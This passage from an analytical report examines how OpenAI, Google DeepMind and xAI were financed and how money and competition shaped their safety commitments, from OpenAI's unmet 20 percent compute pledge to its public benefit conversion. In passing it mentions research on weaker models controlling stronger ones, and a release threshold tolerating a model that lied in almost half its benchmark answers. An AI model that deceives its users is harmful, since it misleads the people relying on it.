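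The crisis is strong evidence that legal control of a company gives a board much less power when staff own valuable shares and the company's main supplier can hire them all. It is weaker evidence that financial pressure would defeat a decision about safety, because the directors never told employees that they were making one. Staff who revolted over an unexplained firing might have accepted a delay to a model that the board could show was dangerous. Still, the crisis gave later directors reason to fear the consequences of acting against the chief executive.

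### What the 20 percent covered

OpenAI had announced its Superalignment team on July 5, 2023, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. The team's goal was to work out within four years how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intentions. The plan relied on scaling. The team would first build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then use "vast amounts of compute" to run it on the problem.

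OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of the promise. At the top, just after introducing the new team, it dedicates 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date" to "this effort". Further down, it dedicates the same 20 percent, over four years, to the whole problem of superintelligence alignment, and says OpenAI expects "many teams to contribute". Under the second version, OpenAI could count work done elsewhere in the company toward the 20 percent. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported that Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

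The words "to date" also limited the promise to a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, however much it bought later. OpenAI did not specify how it would spread that share over the four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said the team never learned whether OpenAI meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the rest in the fourth year.

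Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year in July 2023, and that its total then tripled annually, which is roughly what its finance chief, Sarah Friar, has reported for 2023 to 2025. The three readings would give safety research these shares of the total:

| Year of the promise | OpenAI's total compute | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 1 unit a year, then 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
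| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Even on the most generous reading, the promised share falls below 1 percent by the fourth year. The promise was still valuable in 2023, when few safety researchers had access to large clusters. But OpenAI did not state how much compute it had secured, so outsiders could not check whether it was keeping its word.

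### Why compute shows priorities

AI companies use the same chips to serve customers, train new models and run safety experiments. A company can hire safety researchers and publish principles without taking anything away from its products, but when chips are scarce, giving those researchers compute leaves less for its other work. Chips were scarce in 2023. A month before the Superalignment announcement, Fortune (2023) described an account of a private meeting at which Altman reportedly said that a GPU shortage was delaying OpenAI's short-term plans.

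Compute is still an imperfect measure of safety work. Some valuable safety work needs very little compute, and other work is hard to classify. For example, training a model to refuse dangerous requests also makes it a better product. A laboratory could therefore report a high or low share of compute for safety from the same records, depending on what it counted.

### The refused requests

OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers who needed more in between could ask for "flex" compute. Six people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that its regular budget never came near 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team of the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger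 one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike announced his resignation two days later. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

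Altman and Brockman replied publicly, thanking Leike and saying that OpenAI would have to improve its safety work as its models became more consequential. They put more weight on testing the models OpenAI was building than on theories about controlling future ones. As Kahn reports it, their reply did not address the 20 percent, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. If most of the compute was to come in the fourth year, OpenAI had not yet technically broken its promise, though it no longer had a team to receive the compute.

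Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or shares, and they may have been close to the team and sympathetic to it. They agreed about the compute shortfall, and Leike confirmed publicly that compute had been a problem. Their accounts differed on when the trouble began. Five said that access got worse after the November crisis, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another said that the problems had been there from the start.

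This disagreement affects what the episode can show about financing. Internal politics explains much of the collapse in access if it came only after November, but competition from products and larger models is the likelier cause if the team was short of chips from the beginning. That competition was partly financial, because paying customers and better models helped OpenAI raise the money for more chips. Nothing in Kahn's report suggests that Microsoft or any other investor asked OpenAI to refuse the team. Altman and Brockman may also simply have preferred a different kind of safety research.

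Witnesses at the 2026 trial disagreed about whether OpenAI's mission needed so much compute. Judge Gonzalez Rogers asked Sutskever whether the technology could have become powerful without substantial capital. He answered, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer." Campbell, who left after OpenAI dissolved her team, AGI Readiness, in late 2024, accepted that commercial products needed massive computing power but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

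## OpenAI's conversion to a public benefit corporation, 2024 to 2025

In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, five months after disbanding its Superalignment team. It expected to lose about $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.7 billion. At that rate, the new money would cover about 16 months of losses. OpenAI was still a capped-profit company controlled by a nonprofit. According to CSET (2024), a research center at Georgetown University, it told the new investors that it would become a more traditional for-profit company within two years.

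### Two deadlines

The investors set a penalty for breaking that promise. OpenAI did not publish it, and reports of it differ. The Peak, citing documents the New York Times had seen, reported that the $6.6 billion would turn into debt if OpenAI failed to convert in time. ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain* cites a source who said some investors could renegotiate or take their money back. The reports may describe the same term, since turning the investment into debt could let investors demand repayment, which shareholders usually cannot do.

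SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, set an earlier deadline. Its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) describes an agreement, signed on March 31, to provide up to $40 billion, some of it from co-investors. OpenAI would get $10 billion in April. It would get up to $30 billion more in December if it completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025, or by early 2026 in some circumstances. Otherwise the second payment would be only $10 billion.

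A waterfall is the order in which a company pays its owners and the amount each receives. SoftBank's published condition therefore concerned how profits were divided and did not require the nonprofit to give up control.

Missing the deadlines would have cost OpenAI $20 billion of new money and put the earlier $6.6 billion in doubt. The $20 billion was almost as large as OpenAI's operating loss for 2025. After March 2025, OpenAI had nine months to simplify its structure, which it had previously been free to do at any time.

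### Did investors need ordinary equity?

OpenAI publicly argued for the change on December 27, 2024. It wrote that in 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take on the order of $10 billion (OpenAI, 2024). Its competitors were now investing hundreds of billions, it said, so it would again have to raise more than it had imagined. It added that investors were willing, but that at this scale they "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

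OpenAI planned to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. The PBC would run the business, and the nonprofit would hire staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would get shares in the PBC but would no longer control it.

Conventional equity and "less structural bespokeness" are separate demands. The first gives investors an uncapped share of profits, and the second could also mean ending the nonprofit's control.

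OpenAI's lawyers gave more detail in a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*. They wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because the company could not offer traditional equity, and that the money it had secured was "conditioned on near-term structure changes". SoftBank's announcement confirms the second claim. The first is harder to check because the lawyers named no investors, and they were writing to an official who could oppose the deal. They were also careless with at least one figure, putting the cost of developing GPT-3 in the billions when OpenAI had raised only about $1.2 billion in cash by the time it released the model.

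The lawyers compared OpenAI with Google, which planned to spend $75 billion in 2025, and Meta, which planned to spend up to $65 billion. Those companies could draw on profits from other businesses, so their budgets are weak evidence of what outside investors demand. The lawyers' third example, xAI, is more relevant because it had raised over $12 billion as a PBC with no charitable mission.

Anthropic is the best test of OpenAI's claim that it had to restructure to raise capital. It offers investors unlimited returns but lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of its directors, and it still reached a valuation of $965 billion. No lab has raised comparable sums while permanently capping returns. Microsoft accepted caps on its $13 billion investment, but the investors of October 2024 accepted them only for a limited time. OpenAI therefore has a convincing case that it needed to remove the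 profit caps, but a weak case that it needed to reduce the nonprofit's control.

*OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, by Mowshowitz, argues that even if new investors insisted on uncapped shares, OpenAI might have sold them those and kept the caps on earlier investments. Mowshowitz also doubts that people who had invested at a valuation under $200 billion would want refunds once the company was worth $500 billion. He is probably right about the refunds, although the $500 billion price may have assumed that the conversion would succeed. But SoftBank could have withheld its $20 billion, and Microsoft had a veto over changes to the company's structure, so both could demand something in return for cooperating.

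### Opposition to the first plan

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing the planned conversion on October 9, 2024. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and under that state's law the attorney general represents the people a charity exists to serve, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in his state. He asked OpenAI how it planned to move assets out of the nonprofit, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). Either attorney general could have gone to court to stop the conversion.

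Former employees objected as soon as OpenAI published the plan. Miles Brundage, who had led its work on AI policy, warned of "red flags". He feared that having a rich nonprofit alongside the PBC would leave the PBC free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). Other former employees submitted a court brief in support of Musk that called the 2019 structure a "fundamental safeguard". In a letter to Bonta, OpenAI's lawyers quoted that brief as proof of how well the old structure had protected the mission, and also explained why OpenAI had to change it.

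Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit in February 2025. OpenAI dismissed the bid as a sham meant to disrupt its fundraising. But the offer was about three times the $30 billion at which press reports then valued the nonprofit's planned stake, so critics could still use it to argue that the stake was undervalued. In his lawsuit, Musk later sought up to $134 billion and the reversal of the conversion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, but the jury found that he had sued too late.

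In April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to stop the restructuring and transfer OpenAI's charitable assets to independent charities. The most important legal argument that month came from *An Open Letter* by Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that includes a former OpenAI employee. The letter argues that OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and that building AGI is only a means to that end. On this view, OpenAI could not justify giving up nonprofit control merely by showing that the change would help it raise money and build AGI.

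OpenAI's lawyers replied that if OpenAI could not compete, companies with no charitable mission would control AGI. This is a serious argument for raising the money, but it supports removing the nonprofit from control only if investors would otherwise have refused to invest.

### The reversal of May 2025

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new public benefit corporation. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, wrote that the directors made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta.

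OpenAI still planned to remove the profit caps and have everyone hold ordinary stock. In a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published with the announcement, Altman wrote that making its services broadly available required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. This forecast, which OpenAI used to justify removing the caps, was much larger than the $10 billion forecast it had used to justify creating them in 2019.

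Five weeks earlier, a source had told Fortune (2025) that the restructuring would make the for-profit independent of the nonprofit. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan and still got SoftBank's money. This is the strongest evidence that the investors cared mainly about their returns and would accept nonprofit control.

Not For Private Gain argued that the revised plan still had a serious gap. The capped-profit company's operating agreement put the mission before profit, but directors of an ordinary PBC only have to balance the two. Its second letter warned that even if the nonprofit appointed every director, none would have a legal duty to put the mission first unless OpenAI wrote that duty into the PBC's founding documents.

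### Who owns and controls the new company

OpenAI completed the conversion on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation holds 26 percent (worth about $130 billion), Microsoft holds roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors hold 47 percent. All of them hold stock with uncapped returns.

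The foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take average growth of about 17 percent a year. OpenAI promised "significant additional equity" but did not publish the formula for calculating it.

The foundation appoints all of the PBC's directors through a special class of stock, Class N, and can replace them at any time. Other shareholders can also remove directors with a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). If each share carries one vote, removing a director against the wishes of the foundation, which owns 26 percent, would take about 90 percent of the remaining shares. Microsoft alone could block the removal. The foundation's protection will weaken if later share sales reduce its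 stake.

Every foundation director initially joined the PBC's board except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and a second director was to leave the PBC's board within a year. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the foundation's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the company (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The nonprofit board's firing of Altman in 2023 is a partial counterexample, though it was reversed. Under the new structure, the foundation's directors would have to act through the PBC's board to dismiss a chief executive.

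### The promises to the attorneys general

Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object in exchange for commitments from OpenAI. The memorandum signed by the California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI contains the most detail. It requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. This rule, which OpenAI wrote into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, partly closes the gap that Not For Private Gain had identified.

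The foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require changes or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Kolter chairs the committee, may attend all PBC board meetings, and receives the same information as the PBC's directors. On paper, this power to stop a release is stronger than what the nonprofit had spelled out in 2019. The committee may not decline to use it because of a financial forecast.

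But the rule covers fewer decisions than the old one. When directors set prices, lobby governments or sign contracts for computing power, they may weigh profit against the mission, even though these decisions can make a later halt more expensive. OpenAI defined the committee's powers partly in a board resolution from September 2024 that it had not published. Not For Private Gain also doubted that part-time directors could oversee a company with thousands of employees unless the committee had its own staff and experts.

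OpenAI made several other promises to Bonta:

- The PBC will report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff will be available to meet his office every quarter.
- Most of the PBC's directors will be independent of management, though the PBC's own board decides who counts as independent.
- The PBC will give the foundation reasonable access to its staff, research and models without charge.
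- The foundation will give Bonta 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a reduction in its own rights. He can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review the proposal.

The notice period gives Bonta time to sue, but he has no veto under the memorandum. The foundation's control also lasts only while it holds its Class N stock, which its own board can give up.

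The PBC also has to publish OpenAI's Charter, and Jennings's office expects it to use the Charter's principles in carrying out the mission. Those principles include the 2018 promise to stop competing with a trusted rival and assist it instead. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but noted that the promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

### What the nonprofit gained and gave up

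The reported size of the nonprofit's stake grew during the negotiations. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* put it at about $37.5 billion soon after the October 2024 round, and by September 2025 OpenAI was promising more than $100 billion. Much of that increase came from OpenAI's rising valuation. The $37.5 billion was about 24 percent of a company worth $157 billion, and the nonprofit received 26 percent in the final deal. If a January 2025 report of $30 billion was accurate, the nonprofit gained much more from the later bargaining.

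It is harder to compare the nonprofit's 26 percent stake with the claim it held before. The table does so using David Schizer's estimates of the capped claims, $269 billion for investors and $6 billion for the nonprofit, and treats the company's value as the total it will eventually pay its owners. One column assumes that investors' caps had risen by 20 percent a year for ten years, as the 2023 terms allowed, with no payouts during that time. The table leaves out the warrant and the effect of selling more shares.

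| Total value of OpenAI | Old claim, caps without yearly rises | Old claim, caps after ten years of rises | 26 percent of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $275 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion | $72 billion |
| $500 billion | $231 billion | $6 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | $6 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.73 trillion | $334 billion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.73 trillion | $3.33 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

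The nonprofit is better off with shares than under the old profit caps if OpenAI turns out to be worth less than about $364 billion, or less than about $2.25 trillion assuming the caps would have kept rising for ten years. Above those values the nonprofit is worse off, and its loss grows quickly as OpenAI's value rises.

Uncertainty about OpenAI's future value strengthens the case that the foundation gave up too much. If OpenAI has a one in ten chance of being worth $5 trillion and will otherwise be worth nothing, its expected value is $500 billion, and the foundation's shares are worth $130 billion. The foundation's old claim would be worth $473 billion without the yearly rises in the profit caps and $333 billion with them, because almost all of that claim's value comes from the unlikely $5 trillion outcome.

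At a $5 trillion valuation, the warrant would make up the difference only if it raised the foundation's share from 26 percent to between 67 and 95 percent. Mowshowitz puts the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and perhaps over $500 billion, though he thinks the safety powers are about as good as critics could have hoped for. His estimate is plausible, but outsiders cannot determine the amount without knowing the current caps and the warrant's formula. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to analyze the deal. Bonta relied partly on OpenAI's representation that the terms were fair to the nonprofit.

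The foundation gained earlier access to money, since it no longer had to wait for investors to reach their caps. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) described the shares as a direct path to major resources "before AGI arrives" and announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. Testimony at the 2026 trial put the foundation's equity at over $150 billion, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake*.

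Owning shares also gives the foundation a financial reason to avoid delays. If its safety committee halts an important release and the share price falls, the foundation bears more than a quarter of the loss. Not For Private Gain raised particular concern about the warrant, because its 15-year limit rewards fast growth. The old terms also penalized delay, because the caps rose each year.

On December 26, 2025, SoftBank paid the remaining $22.5 billion it had committed to OpenAI, bringing the total from SoftBank and its co-investors to $41 billion, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). SoftBank then owned about 11 percent of OpenAI, and two months later it agreed to invest another $30 billion.

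### Microsoft's price

On the day OpenAI completed the conversion, Microsoft announced its support and a new agreement with OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) valued its stake at about $135 billion. This was already more than it could have collected under its old cap, which was $92 billion, or $110 billion after one yearly increase.

The new agreement also weakened the AGI clause. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Only its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end sooner, when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft did not name the panel's members or describe the test they would apply.

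Declaring AGI would still have saved OpenAI money by ending its revenue-share payments to Microsoft, so the panel protected Microsoft from a declaration made for financial reasons. The panel also meant that the foundation had lost its clearest right to decide that AGI should not become a commercial product, although the safety committee could still halt a release.

OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure cloud services, about 19 times its revenue for 2025. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, under which OpenAI had to offer it new computing business before going to another supplier. Microsoft could also now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, limits on computing power would apply, but these were far above what was then used to train leading models.

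Microsoft and OpenAI revised the terms again on April 27, 2026. The table combines the terms Microsoft described in January 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) with those in its October 2025 announcement and in Microsoft (2026).

| Subject | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2030, excluding AGI | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
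| Where OpenAI may sell | Service for outside developers only on Azure | The same until AGI, but other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud, normally on Azure first |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Through 2030 | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a fixed total |

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it were unchanged. Two months later they made the revenue payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the AGI clause. His reading fits the new terms, under which the payments and the license both end on fixed dates.

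Revenue-sharing payments between OpenAI and Microsoft are capped at $38 billion in total, according to a report by The Information cited in Outlook Business' *OpenAI and Microsoft have capped total revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion*. OpenAI was considering a public offering, and the cap was likely to make its shares more attractive to investors.

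## Google DeepMind and xAI: the same needs paid for by a parent company, 2014 to 2026

Google DeepMind has had a rich parent company since 2014, so it has not had to convince outside investors of a scaling forecast. Elon Musk's xAI raised money from outside investors until his rocket company, SpaceX, bought it in February 2026. If labs owned by parent companies also delay or weaken their safety commitments, outside fundraising is less likely to be the main reason labs do so.

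### Why DeepMind sold itself to Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. In January 2014 they sold it to Google for $600 million, according to *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 investigation, which drew on 25 mostly anonymous sources. DeepMind had plenty of cash at the time, and Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games.

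Hassabis turned down a higher offer from Facebook. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), he said he cared more about the mission than the price, and thought Google would speed up the work "mostly because they had obviously enormous compute power". If he remembers correctly, compute decided the sale three years before Sutskever estimated what AGI would cost OpenAI. But he gave this explanation 12 years later, when the importance of compute was well known in the industry. Hodson's older account mentions both Google's computing power and its cash, without ranking them.

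### An ethics board with power over AGI

Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would keep DeepMind separate. Before the sale, DeepMind and Google signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which put any AGI technology DeepMind built under the control of an Ethics Board. One of Hodson's sources said the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep its most dangerous technology from Google's control. Another said all three founders sat on the board. The companies did not publish the members' names, and DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement.

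OpenAI's later AGI clause with Microsoft used the same idea and had the same weakness. Both arrangements gave the laboratory power over a technology that did not yet exist, while the company funding the laboratory gained influence over everything developed before then.

Google took over DeepMind's health division in November 2018, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind said that no hospital contract had yet moved to Google and that none would without the hospital's consent. The Ethics Board's authority over AGI did not cover the health team's software for hospital wards.

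### The failed bid for independence

The founders also tried to leave Google altogether. Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded Reid Hoffman, who had helped keep OpenAI running in 2017, to pledge $1 billion toward making DeepMind independent. Their lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years, according to Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, which Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) summarizes.

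One proposal would have given DeepMind a nonprofit's legal structure, on the grounds that no single company should control such powerful technology. Google refused because it had already invested so much money in DeepMind, and in April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that the talks were over. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting, adds that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's future work. DeepMind said it had only explored different structures and still had operational autonomy.

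DeepMind's losses help explain why the founders had so little bargaining power:

| Year | DeepMind's loss |
|---|---|
| 2017 | £282 million |
| 2019 | £477 million (about $660 million) |

At the 2019 rate, Hoffman's $1 billion would have lasted about 18 months. It might have run out sooner, because an independent DeepMind could have lost its fees from other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent. Those fees came to £54 million in 2017. DeepMind would also have had to rent or buy the machines that Google supplied.

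It is unclear how much of the problem was compute, because nobody has published a figure for the computing power DeepMind used. The largest known expense in 2017 was staff, at £200 million. If DeepMind's only income was the £54 million from Alphabet, staff accounted for about 60 percent of its costs. Google reportedly objected to the total it had spent. Compute was probably the hardest thing to replace, but DeepMind also needed a wealthy owner to pay its staff.

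Money from a parent also comes on softer terms than money from a lender. *Should we break up Google DeepMind*, an opinion piece critical of the company, puts the debt that Google forgave DeepMind at $1.5 billion. A parent can cancel such a debt because it owns the company that owes it. In return, Google had more power over DeepMind than Microsoft had over OpenAI. Microsoft needed contracts and vetoes to protect its investment, whereas Google could refuse to let DeepMind leave.

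### The merger with Google Brain

ChatGPT's success in late 2022 made Google fear for its search business and declare a "code red", an internal emergency. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge. *Google's big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team* quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying the combined group would "significantly accelerate our progress". Hassabis has since given a more specific reason for the merger, saying that even Google did not have enough compute for two frontier projects.

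The merger gave DeepMind more compute and made it much more important to Google's business. Hassabis now calls it the "engine room" that supplies models to Search, YouTube and Chrome. In its 2024 accounts, DeepMind describes itself as a provider of specialist research and development to other companies in the group. A laboratory in that position must keep its parent's products up to date, even if it has no investors of its own.

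Alphabet's cash gives DeepMind some freedom. Axios reports that Google funds a smaller share of its AI spending with debt than any other large cloud company. When Axios asked Hassabis at Davos whether he felt pressure to earn money through advertising, he said he felt no immediate need for "knee-jerk decisions". OpenAI was then testing advertisements and expected to lose $14 billion in 2026.

By summer that freedom looked narrower. Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed three release dates, and engineers blamed the company for neglecting coding. One described working 60-hour weeks "because it is a race" (Nolan, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, 2026). On August 5 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and became its chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a Google senior vice president who reports to Pichai, took over running the laboratory,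 according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

Three engineers told Nolan that DeepMind was losing its independence. Google denied this, saying the laboratory would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. Hassabis explained the change by saying that AGI was close and he wanted to concentrate on it. Euronext reported that Alphabet's shares fell 4 percent after the news, so DeepMind's affairs now matter to stock market investors, although they hold shares only in its parent.

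### xAI's changes of form

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a public benefit corporation. State records show that it had dropped that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. xAI did not announce the change, and OpenAI's lawyers apparently missed it when they cited xAI's $12 billion as money raised by a public benefit corporation. xAI announced almost all of that funding after the change, so the example is weak evidence of what investors will accept from a public benefit corporation.

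xAI then raised money in most of the ways open to a private company:

| Date | Transaction |
|---|---|
| May and December 2024 | Two share sales of $6 billion each |
| March 2025 | Merger with Musk's social network X, paid for in shares |
| July 2025 | $5 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity |
| January 2026 | A $20 billion share sale |
| February 2026 | Takeover by SpaceX, paid for in shares |

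The mergers also changed what an investor in xAI owned. After March 2025, a shareholder had a stake in a social network and its debts as well as in an AI laboratory. After February 2026, that stake also included rockets and Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service.

### What SpaceX told investors

On May 20, 2026, SpaceX published its prospectus for a stock market listing. Tunguz, an investor who analyzed it, gives revenue, operating margin and capital spending for each of the company's three businesses. The profits and losses below are calculated from his margins.

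| Business, 2025 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink | $11.4 billion | $4.4 billion profit | $4.2 billion |
| Space launches | $4.1 billion | $0.7 billion loss | $3.8 billion |
| AI, including X | $3.2 billion | $6.4 billion loss | $12.7 billion |

AI accounted for 17 percent of revenue and 61 percent of capital spending. Starlink's profit would have covered about 70 percent of the AI business's operating loss, leaving nothing for new data centers.

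Spending then accelerated. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX put $7.72 billion of its $10.1 billion in capital spending into AI, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. Its cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion in those three months, and it had $29.1 billion of debt. At that pace, the remaining cash would have lasted less than six months. Alphabet could fund DeepMind from advertising profits, but SpaceX, xAI's parent, needed outside money almost as urgently as xAI had.

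SpaceX therefore gave investors its own forecast. It estimated its potential market at $28.5 trillion and attributed 93 percent of that to AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). Its AI business had $818 million in revenue in the quarter before the filing. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) concluded that the listing depended far more on expected growth and investors' deference to Musk than on the existing business.

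The new shareholders got very little control. Musk held 93.6 percent of a class of shares with ten votes each, which gave him 85.1 percent of all votes. *The SpaceX IPO filing is filled with AI bets, Starship dreams* (2026) reports that he would keep more than half of the votes after the listing, enough to exempt SpaceX from some rules on independent directors. He would also be chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever had refused to give Musk this kind of control over an AGI project. SpaceX investors can sell their shares or decline to buy more, but they cannot outvote him on whether to release or delay a model.

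Results since the listing have fit the forecast better. AI revenue reached $7.56 billion in the third quarter, up from $813 million a year earlier, and passed Starlink's. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, attributes the growth to computing leases, including reported deals with Anthropic and Google, and to SpaceX's purchase of the coding company Cursor. But AI capital spending that quarter was $16.44 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). That was more than twice the revenue, and more than SpaceX had spent on AI in all of 2025.

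### Safety promises under a parent company

Google first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, it names dangerous abilities and the protections that should be in place when a model reaches them. In February 2025 Google revised the framework and wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

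The next month Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. Google published a short card about three weeks after the release, so the public was using the model before outsiders could read about the tests. The delay doesn't show that the model was unsafe.

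xAI was slower. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published the model card about six weeks later, together with a risk framework that it had promised for May. Under one of that framework's tests, xAI could release a model that lied in almost half of its answers on a benchmark of honesty under pressure. Among the laboratories that relied on outside investors, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with no safety report at all, saying it was not a frontier model, while Anthropic published a long report on the day it released Claude Opus 4 that May. The source of a laboratory's money does not predict which of them published on time.

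A lab's source of funding also doesn't predict how it dealt with the military. In February 2025 Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis and another Google executive, James Manyika, defended the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, and more than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Nolan reports that OpenAI and xAI made similar deals. Anthropic, which depended on outside investors, kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon ordered the military to stop using its products.

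Competition explains Google's conduct better than fundraising does. Google had enough money to delay releasing AI, but a delay would not have stopped its rivals from taking its users. Mallaby argues that the incentives for a gradual release of AI "crumbled" once consumers had embraced ChatGPT. *Book review*, an essay on his biography, quotes Hassabis as telling him five months later, "This is wartime". According to the same essay, OpenAI had rushed ChatGPT out because of a false rumor that Anthropic was about to release something similar.

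Outside investors may still have influenced Google indirectly by funding the rivals it was racing against. They also made those rivals attractive to Google's staff. Employees told Nolan that colleagues were leaving for laboratories that had not yet gone public, hoping to become very rich. A laboratory with a parent company also still faces financial pressure. Google wanted a return on DeepMind long before ChatGPT, as its refusal in 2021 showed.

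This section covers only two laboratories, and xAI is a poor test of how a parent company affects a lab. xAI was raising money from outside investors when it published Grok 4's safety documents late, and its present parent has also had to raise outside money. DeepMind is a better test, but Google had an unusually strong reason to fear falling behind because of its search business.

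## Contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing, 2025 to 2026

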